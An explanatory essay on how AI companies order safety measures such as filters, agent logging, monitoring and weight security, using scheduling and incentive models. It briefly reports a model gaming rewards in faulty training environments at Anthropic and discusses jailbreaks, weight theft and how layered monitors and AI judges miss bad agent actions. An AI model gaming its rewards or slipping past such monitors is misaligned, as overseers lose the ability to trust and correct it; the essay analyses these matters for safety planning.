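# How organizations decide which AI safety measures to implement first

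## What counts as a safety measure and who decides the order

An AI safety measure is anything an organization does to lower the chance or the size of harm from an AI system. Developers (companies that train AI models) and deployers (companies that use another firm's model in their own products) don't have enough people to carry out every measure on their lists at once, so they do some before others.

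A developer with one free engineering team could assign it to one of three safety measures. The team could build a filter that catches dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, before a user sees them. It could build a system that logs the actions of the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. Or it could strengthen the protection of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that a thief can't copy them and run the model without any filter.

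All three jobs appear in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as strong as its first generation. It also plans an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical development work and AI that searches them for trouble, and research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. A company of that size can work on all three at once, but it still has to decide which one gets the best engineers this quarter. Looking at the risks doesn't settle that, because each measure has gaps. The filter does nothing about stolen weights, and securing the weights helps little if anyone can get the same answers through the chat window. The logs block nothing unless a person or a program reads them and acts.

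### Six kinds of measure

Most of what companies do for safety fits under six headings:

- Testing: before release, staff switch off a model's habit of refusing and measure how far it could help a novice make a biological weapon.
- Safeguards on use: a classifier (a model that scores text) stops a dangerous answer while the main model is still writing it.
- Monitoring: a cheap model skims finished answers and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
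- Security: an engineer who wants access to the weights needs a colleague's approval, and the access expires.
- Incident response: someone finds a new way past the filter, and a team retrains the filter against it.
- Governance: a named executive has to sign before a model ships.

The example for testing follows OpenAI's framework. The examples for safeguards, monitoring, security and incident response follow plans in Anthropic's public log of its policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Here, "safeguard" means a measure that blocks or limits harm directly, such as the filter or the lock on the weights. Tests and logs don't count as safeguards because they only help people detect problems.

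Other people classify safety measures differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. All twelve promised safeguards on the models they deploy, and eleven promised security for the weights. Only seven committed to testing a model at its full strength. Monitoring and incident response are not among METR's nine elements, but both appear within other commitments.

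Anthropic sorts the goals in its public safety roadmap into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Alignment, which means making sure the model doesn't cause harm on its own, is hard to place under the six headings because it changes the model itself, while most other measures are controls placed around the model. It is probably closest to safeguards on use.

### From proposal to working measure

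Almost anyone can propose a measure, but proposals usually come from the safety or security team, sometimes from the legal department in response to a new law, and sometimes from outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, a critic's list, puts security for weights and code first, followed by control, meaning precautions that should hold even if a model is working against the company. The critic admits to not justifying most of the choices. Lists like this can be sensible and still not be implemented, because their writers have no staff to assign to the work.

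*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an unusually good insider's account of how Anthropic came to prioritize its filter. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its safety policy. That policy required models above a certain level of ability to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. According to Karnofsky, researchers gave the filter priority largely because of this requirement.

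Next, a team has to take the measure on, and this filter needed several. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers, keep it fast and cheap, and rework those systems whenever it changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, and ruled on requests for exemptions. Others had to get partner companies that offer the same models on their own platforms to run the same filter. At this stage, product leads and engineering managers make much of the real decision, because they control people's time. Karnofsky describes colleagues who were busy, had other top priorities and held their own views about what was dangerous. A Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, met regularly with people in many departments to coordinate the work. Without that push, Karnofsky expects that some people would have cared about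 the filter and others wouldn't, and that it would have ended up weak because so many things had to go right. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

Then the measure competes for staff and computing power, and here executives decide. In a financial filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply. The quotation comes from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model of a developer that splits its chips among three uses. The model starts with 50 percent for research that makes models more capable, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. (Those shares come from a forecasting group's scenario. They are not any company's accounts.)

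Extra computing power for safety has to come from either customer service or capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but keeps new models on schedule, while taking it from research delays the next model. Either choice hurts someone in the company, who usually has a manager who can object. Gan also finds a reason to put computing power into safety early. Knowledge from safety research lowers the danger at every later stage, so the same work protects less if it comes late.

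Promises about computing power are hard for outsiders to check. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. To confirm that OpenAI kept this pledge, an outsider would have to tell safety research from capability research. Gan points out that this is difficult, partly because genuine safety work can also make models more capable.

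After resources, the next factor is the release date. If a model can't ship without the filter, the product lead who wants to ship it has a reason to help with the filter. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release. Companies differ a good deal in who judges whether those conditions are met. The table draws on METR for the situation in December 2025 and on Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

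| Company | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board hears afterwards |
| Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | Senior leadership; alarming test results go to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel |
| Meta | A leadership team, after review by research or product teams |
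| Cohere | The chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Naver | The board or its risk committee, on issues that a working group sends up |

In most of these companies, specialists write the assessment and executives decide. Boards get involved late, except at Naver and, in one situation, at Anthropic. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

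But approving a release is a different decision from choosing who gets engineers next quarter. Anthropic's policy touches on staffing by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". The policy can't guarantee that the officer will prevail over a product lead with a deadline.

Safety measures are harder to prioritize when no launch depends on them. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic put so much effort into a few prominent protections for its model weights, especially a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, that it may have neglected the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements across the whole company. Probably no launch ever waited on any one of these improvements. Anthropic's remedy is a public roadmap of goals, many of them with dates. The company hopes that the prospect of publicly missing a goal will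 push it to do work that would otherwise slip. Anthropic concedes that such work is "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource" because it can conflict with immediate commercial aims.

In the last stage, someone checks the measure or it is forgotten. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it reported that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it said rushing made the tests worse. The company also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a reviewer can confirm that staff wrote a report on the filter without learning whether the filter works.

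Even people inside a company may disagree about when a safety measure is finished, and the company may later change the standard. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought Anthropic's security standard required stopping even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights from stealing them. Others thought it required much less, and Karnofsky thinks the company would probably meet that lower standard without its new data limits. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers.

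### What moves a measure up or down the list

Four drivers do much of the work in explaining the order, and the choice between filter, logs and weight security shows each of them.

Visibility is how easily people outside the responsible team can see that a measure exists and credit someone for it. Any user who asks a forbidden question sees the filter, but outsiders can't tell good weight security from none until someone steals the weights.

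A measure's political cost is the resistance it meets inside an organization from people whose goals, budgets or deadlines it harms. For example, strict limits on access to a model's weights slow down the researchers who work with the weights every day, and those researchers are in a good position to object.

A measure has an owner when a named person or team is assigned to it and has the authority and resources to carry it out. Logs often have no owner, because the engineers who produce them, the security staff who store them and the safety staff who want to read them may report to different managers.

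One safety measure depends on another when it has little or no effect until the other is in place. For example, a plan for responding to a misbehaving agent is of little use without a record of what the agent did.

Safety culture, the shared habits that determine what people do when safety and output conflict, underlies all four. Suppose an engineer finds, the evening before a launch, that the filter fails in Portuguese. At two companies with identical rules, the engineer might call the safety team at one and open a ticket for next month at the other. Karnofsky describes a related habit, in which people who have to build a measure they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its spirit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, asks companies to promote "a healthy risk culture", a commitment that is hard to verify.

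### What the evidence can show

Company documents are the largest source, and they mix plans with accounts of what has already been done. In October 2024 Anthropic published seventeen planned security controls, from clearance levels for staff to decoy copies of model weights. It said many were already in place, without identifying them. Readers can learn from this which controls the company thought important, but not the order in which they took effect.

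Insiders' accounts also describe the arguments and office politics, but insiders have a stake in how these are seen. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, so Karnofsky's account of what went wrong under the old version also helps justify the new one. The account deserves more trust where it reflects badly on the company, as when it describes neglected security work.

Researchers have mostly relied on asking people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 practitioner studies, of which 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work. Interviews and surveys are good at showing why staff think a measure stalled, but they are weaker on dates, which people misremember. Incident reviews do give dates, often to the hour, but people write them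 only after something has gone wrong, so there is no such record of a measure that came a year late and was never needed.

Few organizations publish dated records of when each safety measure began to work. One exception is Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished or replaced roadmap goals. It shows that the company set a goal on internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) on February 19, 2026, with a target of January 1, 2027, and marked it complete, by its own assessment, on October 6, 2026.

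## How some measures depend on others

A reviewer can use an archive of dated goals like Anthropic's to see which measures came first, but judging whether that order made sense requires some idea of the best order. The best order depends on how the measures affect each other. For example, the same monitoring system can be very useful at a company with good logs and useless at a company without them.

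### Prerequisites, weakest links and layers

Logging is a prerequisite for monitoring, so the formula is a multiplication:

benefit of monitoring = r × L × M

The harm that monitoring prevents is r × L × M, where r is the harm it prevents when everything works. L is 1 if the company has logs and 0 if it doesn't, and M is 1 if engineers have finished the monitoring system and 0 if they haven't. A finished system without logs prevents no harm, because r × 0 × 1 is zero.

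Real logs are usually somewhere in between, so L and M become fractions. If the logs cover 60 percent of what the agents do and the monitor detects 80 percent of the bad actions in them, the monitor catches 48 percent of all bad actions. Raising log coverage by ten points would increase that to 56 percent, while improving the monitor by ten points would increase it only to 54 percent. The monitoring team will probably be tempted to improve the monitor anyway, since that's the part it controls.

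Weakest links are a different matter, and they come up when an attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose someone wants a model's help with a weapon and has two ways to get it. Jailbreaking the filter works 30 percent of the time, and stealing the weights works 10 percent of the time. An attacker who knows this will try the jailbreak, so the chance of harm is the larger of the two numbers:

P(harm) = max(p_jailbreak, p_theft) = max(30%, 10%) = 30%

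If the security team halves the chance of theft from 10 to 5 percent, the chance of harm is still 30 percent. Halving the chance of a jailbreak lowers the chance of harm to 15 percent. But reducing the chance of a jailbreak below 10 percent would have no further effect without better protection of the weights. Anthropic makes a similar weakest-link argument for broad security work.

Strictly, this holds only for an attacker who picks the best route and tries it once. An attacker who picks one of the two routes at random succeeds 20 percent of the time, and halving the chance that theft succeeds lowers that to 17.5 percent. If the routes' chances are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 37 percent of the time, and the same halving lowers that to 33.5 percent. Jailbreakers and thieves are also often different people. An intelligence service may be able to steal weights, but a lone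 amateur has almost no chance of doing so.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) looks at weakest links from the defenders' side, using an economic model in which several people each choose how much effort x to put into a shared system. If two people pile stones on the same stretch of city wall, the city's protection depends on the sum of their efforts, x₁ + x₂. If each builds a separate stretch and the enemy comes over the lowest one, protection depends on the smaller effort, min(x₁, x₂). If each builds a separate wall and only the highest matters, it depends on the larger effort, max(x₁, x₂).

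In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by putting in more effort than the person who does the least, so the person with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everyone. By this reasoning, a filter team that expects the weights to stay badly protected has little incentive to perfect the filter. Varian also finds that weakest-link systems get less reliable as more people join, since a bigger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. When efforts add up, more people make the system more reliable, because the person with the lowest costs can do the work while the others free ride. For weakest links, Varian proposes a standard of care for each person, with liability for anyone who falls below it.

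Some harms happen only if several measures fail together. A dangerous request might have to get past the model's own training to refuse, then the filter, then a monitor that reads finished answers. If these layers fail independently of each other, their chances of failure multiply:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining safety measures depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same situations, they will fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten layers will add no protection.

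In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether the miss rates of safety layers multiply when the layers are combined, using 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked, such as deleting a production database. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. The rules missed 13.4 percent of the actions and one judge missed 10.5 percent. Multiplying those rates gives an expected miss rate of about 1.4 percent for the two together, and the actual rate was 1.3 percent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent had an expected combined rate of 1.1 percent, but together they missed 5.2 percent.

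The value of a measure depends on what the company already has. A company with one such judge would gain much more from adding the rules than a second judge, even though the rules perform worse on their own. Yang also tried an extra pack of rules for cloud systems. It cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The test had no attacker who adapts to the defenses, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of the bad actions in a set of cases from areas they weren't written for. The judges also depend partly on human review. They could pass a case to a human, and one judge did so with 47 of the 560 actions. Whether that counts as a catch depends on whether the company has someone to review the case, and changing how these cases were counted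 reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

AI checkers may also become worse backups for each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Human checkers can also be poor backups for each other, though for a different reason. Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) shows that adding a second or third person to check the same thing can make a system less reliable, because each person relies on the others.

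### A model of the best order

Operations researchers have a standard model for deciding which job to do first. Suppose one team carries out safety measures one at a time. Measure i takes tᵢ weeks, and once it works, it cuts expected harm by rᵢ a week. The company bears that harm until the measure starts working at time Cᵢ, so the wait costs rᵢ × Cᵢ. The best order is the one with the lowest total:

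cost = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + … + rₙCₙ

If no measure depends on another, the team should divide each measure's r by its t and start with the highest ratio, as W. E. Smith showed in 1956. The measure with the highest ratio prevents the most harm per week of work.

*Elements of Scheduling* (2020), in a chapter by Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and Shmoys, proves this by swapping adjacent items on the list. Suppose a filter needs two weeks of work, an exercise needs three, and each will cut harm by 3 units a week once finished. Doing the exercise first delays the filter by three weeks, which allows 9 more units of harm. Doing the filter first delays the exercise by two weeks, which allows 6. The order of these two doesn't affect when anything else on the list is finished, so the filter, which has the higher ratio (1.5 against 1), should go first. Any list that isn't in ratio order contains an adjacent pair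 with the lower ratio first, which the team could swap to reduce total harm.

Choosing which safety measures to implement first is harder when some depend on others. One hypothetical measure is a red-team exercise, in which outside experts attack the company's systems, and the company publishes the results and fixes the problems they found.

| Measure | Weeks of work (t) | Cut in harm per week (r) | r/t |
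|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 4 | 0 on its own | 0 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 12, but only with logs | 6 |
| Filter | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Published red-team exercise with fixes | 3 | 3 | 1 |

All four together take eleven weeks in any order. What changes is how long the company waits for each benefit.

| Order | Monitoring works from | Filter works from | Exercise pays off from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
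| Logging, monitoring, filter, exercise | week 6 | week 8 | week 11 | 72 + 24 + 33 = 129 |
| Filter, exercise, logging, monitoring | week 11 | week 2 | week 5 | 132 + 6 + 15 = 153 |
| Monitoring, filter, exercise, logging | week 11 | week 4 | week 7 | 132 + 12 + 21 = 165 |

A manager who always picks the job with the best immediate return will start with the filter and end up with a cost of 153. Logging has no return of its own, so the manager chooses it only when nothing else is available. This also delays monitoring, which depends on logging, even though monitoring is worth twice as much as the filter and the exercise combined.

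Starting with monitoring and leaving logging until last is even worse, but it looks good on a status report. The team reports monitoring done in week 2, the filter in week 4 and the exercise in week 7. Anyone who counts the benefit of monitoring from week 2 will calculate a cost of 57, when the real figure is 165. Smith's rule also gives this order if the person applying it doesn't know that monitoring needs logs. For nine weeks, the company has a monitoring system with no logs to check. If serious harm could happen in that time, this is a critical gap, meaning a period in which a needed measure is missing, often while other measures make the risk look covered.

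Both of these expensive orders are examples of out-of-order adoption, which means putting a measure in place before one it depends on or before one that would lower risk more for the same effort.

Building monitoring before logging raises the cost only if the team does other work between the two. If the team builds monitoring, then logging, then the filter and the exercise, the cost is again 129, because monitoring starts to work in week 6 either way.

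To find the best order, the team can treat logging and monitoring as one block. The block takes six weeks and cuts harm by 12 a week, so its ratio is 2. That is higher than the filter's 1.5 and the exercise's 1, so the block goes first.

This result depends a good deal on the numbers. If monitoring cut harm by less than 9 a week, the block's ratio would fall below 1.5 and the filter should go first. If it cut harm by less than 6, the exercise should come before the block too, and the manager who chases immediate returns would be right. The filter should also go first if logging overruns to more than six weeks, even if monitoring still cuts harm by 12 a week.

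Logs can be worth more than this when several measures need them. Suppose monitoring cuts harm by only 8 a week, so the filter should go first. Then suppose the company adds a plan for responding to misbehaving agents, which also needs logs, takes two weeks and cuts harm by 5 a week. Logging, monitoring and the response plan together take eight weeks and cut harm by 13 a week, a ratio of about 1.6, so logging should go first again. A company that judges logging by its usefulness to one team may therefore start it too late.

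With many dependencies, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Goemans and Williamson (2000), in *Two-Dimensional Gantt Charts and a Scheduling Algorithm of Lawler*, credit the proof to Lawler, who published it in 1978, and to Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan. Lawler also found a fast method for simple dependencies, such as separate chains. But four measures are enough to make that method fail if monitoring needs both logs and a written definition of misuse, while the response plan needs only the logs.

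In practice, this is probably a minor problem for a company. Four measures have only 24 possible orders, and a computer can easily find the best order for a dozen. For longer lists, the team can use a good shortcut that Goemans and Williamson also describe. Among groups of measures that include all their own prerequisites, the team finds the one with the highest total r divided by total t. It implements that group first, then repeats the search with the remaining measures. The team can work through each group in any order that puts prerequisites first, and the total cost will never be more than twice the lowest possible.

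### Where the model goes wrong

The biggest weakness is that r is a guess. Nobody can look up how much harm per week a monitoring system would prevent at a company that has never had one, and in the example the difference between 8 and 10 determines which measure goes first. Experts can offer opinions, but their answers depend on what they are asked. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness, which is much like ranking by r and then by r/t.

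A national strategy to deter attacks on AI ranked first for importance. The top three measures for cost-effectiveness were a library of security resources, specifications for red-teaming and playbooks for responding to incidents, none of which made the top ten for importance. A safety team that asks its experts what matters most may therefore get a very different list from one that asks what to do first. However, the rankings are about the whole field, and some of the people who designed the study work for a company that sells red-teaming.

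The model also assumes that r stays the same, while the danger from AI tends to grow as models become more capable. *Elements of Scheduling* has a version of Smith's rule for payments that lose value over time, and the same swapping argument works for harm that grows. If the harm from every missing measure grows at the same rate g, the team should rank measures by

r / (1 − e^(−gt))

instead of r/t. The change favors big, slow measures. Later weeks are more dangerous than early ones, so it matters more to have the big measures ready by then. In the example, if the danger doubled every ten weeks, logging and monitoring should come first whenever monitoring is worth more than about 7.9 a week, instead of 9. That's a fairly small shift for very fast growth. A more general result, in *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling*, covers several other ways in which costs can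 change over time.

Most developers have more than one team, which changes the answer more. Suppose one team builds logging while another builds the filter and then monitoring. Logging and monitoring are both ready in week 4, either team can finish the exercise by week 7, and the total cost is 75. But this works only if the second team can build monitoring before there are logs to test it on, perhaps because the two teams agreed on a format in advance. If it has to wait for the logs, the lowest possible total cost is 93. *Elements of Scheduling* notes that finding the best order for several teams is NP-hard even without dependencies. Real teams are also less flexible than those in the model, since the people who train filters often can't do security engineering.

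The example also assumes that each measure works either fully or not at all. But a company could log its riskiest agents first. Suppose the first week of logging covers half of the risk and the other three weeks cover the rest. The team does the first week of logging, then monitoring, then the rest of the logging, then the filter and the exercise. From week 3, monitoring prevents half of the harm it targets, and from week 6 it prevents all of it. The total cost drops from 129 to 111. For a manager with one team, splitting up a prerequisite like this may be the most useful technique here.

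Finally, when attackers adapt, the r of one measure depends on the others. The attacker described earlier can jailbreak the filter 30 percent of the time or steal the weights 10 percent of the time, and the company can reduce either figure to 5 percent. If it fixes the filter first, the chance of harm falls from 30 to 10 percent, and fixing the weights then reduces it to 5. If it fixes the weights first, the chance stays at 30 percent until it also fixes the filter. The total improvement is the same, but weight security looks worth 5 percentage points in one order and nothing in the other, so a single r for each measure can't represent its effect.

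Varian adds an attacker to the model of shared effort and finds two outcomes. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what's at stake, than it costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it costs the defender more, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A company facing well-funded thieves may be in the second position, in which case it can't treat security as a job it can finish in a few weeks.

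Given all this, I would not trust the model to choose between two measures with similar ratios.

 It's better at catching large mistakes, such as leaving logging until last when several other measures need it.

### Ordered lists from other fields

Some fields that have faced the same problem for longer have settled on standard orders. Safety engineers, for example, use a hierarchy of controls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an international standard's version, which starts with inherently safe design, then adds guards and protective devices, and ends with information for the user. For a factory press, that means first trying to design a machine that can't crush a hand, then fitting a guard, and only then putting up a warning sign.

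The hierarchy places a machine that can't crush a hand above a sign because a sign works only if people read it and obey it. But it ranks measures only by how well they work (r), not by how long they take. A factory that puts up the sign today and redesigns the press over the next year isn't doing anything wrong, as long as it finishes the redesign.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* tries to apply the idea to AI, putting changes to training data first, then changes to the model, then controls in the system around the model, and finally measures in the wider world. It also says that existing standards offer limited help because the measures are so specific to AI. The case for this order rests on an analogy and is weaker for AI than for a press. An engineer can see that a press has no moving part that could reach a hand, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that its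 training has removed a dangerous ability or habit, so even a supposedly safer model may need controls around it.

Computer security has a more detailed list, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. CIS's *Implementation Groups* divides 153 recommended protections into three stages. CIS recommends that every organization start with the 56 protections in group 1. Group 2 adds 74 for organizations with more resources and more at risk, and group 3 adds the last 23, which are meant to limit sophisticated attacks.

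The list's order follows several of the dependencies in the worked example. An inventory of the company's computers is the first item, since nobody can protect a machine they don't know about. Collecting logs is in group 1, while reviewing them and bringing security alerts together in one place come in group 2. Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, also start in group 2.

Organizations kept asking CIS what to do first, so it had its community of experts sort the protections by difficulty and cost. CIS's *Getting a Grip on Basic Cyber Hygiene* adds other criteria for the first group, such as whether an organization can start without specialist knowledge and can buy tools for the job. This ordering is close to doing the shortest jobs first, which Smith's rule recommends when all jobs are equally valuable. It can be a poor order when the jobs differ a lot in value.

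The evidence for group 1 is encouraging but limited. CIS compared its protections with a catalogue of attackers' techniques and found that group 1 can defend against 77 percent of the techniques used in malware attacks and 78 percent of those used in ransomware attacks. The comparison did not measure how many attacks the protections actually stopped, and it did not test the order within the group or whether another 56 protections would have done better. Testing the order would require comparing similar organizations that adopted the same protections in different orders.

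CIS has begun to apply its list to AI. It published the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) in April and a workbook in July that covers language models, agents and the connections between agents and their tools. A company that uses agents but completes only group 1 will have logs that nobody has to read, which may help investigators only after an incident.

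## How visibility affects which measures come first

In the scheduling model, a team ranks measures by how much harm they prevent and how long they take. Real managers also think about who will notice, and outsiders notice a filter or a published policy much sooner than good logs. If people get credit mainly for what others can see, visible measures will tend to come early, even when hidden ones would prevent more harm.

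Researchers studying factories, pay and bureaucracy worked out several ways that visibility can affect what an organization does first, long before organizations had to choose between AI safety measures such as filters and logs.

### No credit for prevention

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so many companies start improvement programs and get so little from them. They did more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors, and built a simulation from what they saw. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

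Their model starts with a gap between what managers want from a process and what it delivers. Managers can ask people to work more, or they can have them improve the process. An extra hour of work gives an extra hour of output. An hour of improvement can make every later hour more productive, but only after a delay, and sometimes it fails. Managers under pressure therefore usually ask for more work, which leads to a loop:

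1. People give up breaks and evenings to meet the target.
2. When that isn't enough, they cut maintenance, training and documentation.
3. Output rises, because a machine doesn't break on the day someone skips its maintenance.
4. Months later the process gets worse and the gap opens again.
5. Managers add more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

In what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap, an organization raises output in the short term by cutting the improvement work that sustains it. Managers rarely notice the trap because the early gain looks like success. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the total and concludes that each worker had six hours of slack, three times the real figure. Companies in the trap also tend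 to promote people who rescue late projects, and those people then favor others like themselves.

This could also apply to AI safety. An engineer might spend a month checking that every route to a model passes through the filter. If the work succeeds, no incident occurs, but in most months none would have occurred anyway. A colleague who stays up all night to block a jailbreak spreading online can point to a much clearer achievement at the next performance review.

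Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a situation close to the capability trap. Anthropic trains its models partly in simulated environments that reward them for completing tasks, but faults in some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faulty ones were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

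Unlike most of the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, Anthropic then stopped to fix its process. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. So companies can get out of the trap. But the problem was already visible by then, because in February Anthropic had thrown away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards.

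### Rewards for the measurable task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only part of a job, rewarding that part may lead workers to neglect the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

A simplified version of their model has one team and two tasks. The team puts effort a into a filter and effort b into protecting the model's weights. Executives can measure the filter's results but not the security work, so they pay a reward w for each unit of a. The team also cares about both tasks for their own sake, which is worth m per unit of effort. Effort is tiring, and work on one task makes work on the other harder by an amount k, which lies between 0 and 1. The team chooses a and b to maximize

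(m + w)a + mb − ½a² − ½b² − kab

It adds effort to each task until one more unit would no longer be worth the strain. Setting the derivative for each task to zero gives

a + kb = m + w

b + ka = m

and solving these two equations gives

a = [m(1 − k) + w] / (1 − k²)

b = [m(1 − k) − kw] / (1 − k²)

The reward w has a plus sign in the formula for the filter and a minus sign in the formula for security. With m = 6 and k = 0.5, the results are:

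| Reward for filter work (w) | Filter effort (a) | Security effort (b) | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The reward helps if protection depends on the total effort across the measures. But if attackers target the weakest measure, the reward makes the company less safe, even though the team works harder and the filter improves. Holmström and Milgrom prove that in one version of their model, where the product is worthless without the hidden task, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

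The damage also depends on k. If k is zero, the security effort stays at 6 whatever the executives pay for the filter. That might be roughly true of a company where separate specialists do the two jobs. It's less likely where both jobs need the same infrastructure engineers or the same executive's attention. Praise from customers or a good grade from a safety rating could have the same effect as money.

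### Policies without practice

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the visible measure at least gets better. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan were more pessimistic. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organizations adopt departments, job titles and procedures partly because society expects them. These bring approval and funding, whether or not they help anyone do the work.

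Official procedures can also interfere with the work. Managers deal with this by separating the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The procedure stays in the written rules, staff work as before, and nobody inspects very closely. Hospitals, one of their examples, can show that they treat patients without having to show that they cure them.

A decoupled AI company would publish a framework that requires a test and appoint an officer to oversee it, but its engineers would keep releasing models without running the test. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company that runs the test. Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theoretical argument with examples, so it doesn't measure how common such companies are.

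### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies from outside in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the ten indicators for information sharing together count as much as the four for safety frameworks.

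Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the index lists as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Companies' reports on internal and external tests | C+ | C+ | C+ |
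| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmarks, plus documents and news reports | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Published plans, research papers, company statements | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and track record | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures, pledges, public statements | B+ | B- | B- |

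Only the four benchmark indicators test a running model, for instance by checking how it responds to harmful requests. Three other safeguard indicators in the same domain cover watermarks on AI output, user privacy, and protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its restrictions. For these, the experts depend much more on what companies disclose. One indicator covers monitoring inside the companies, and its evidence also comes from public statements and survey answers. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised, but most accounts of those tests come from the companies themselves.

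The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A developer could therefore raise its grade by publishing a better plan for securing its weights, while carrying out the plan would add little or nothing to the grade.

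The grades fit the idea that visible work comes first. The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing, and existential safety, which includes internal monitoring, was every company's worst domain or tied for worst. But this is weak evidence, because publishing a document is much easier than working out how to control a very capable AI, and a B in one domain may not mean the same as a B in another.

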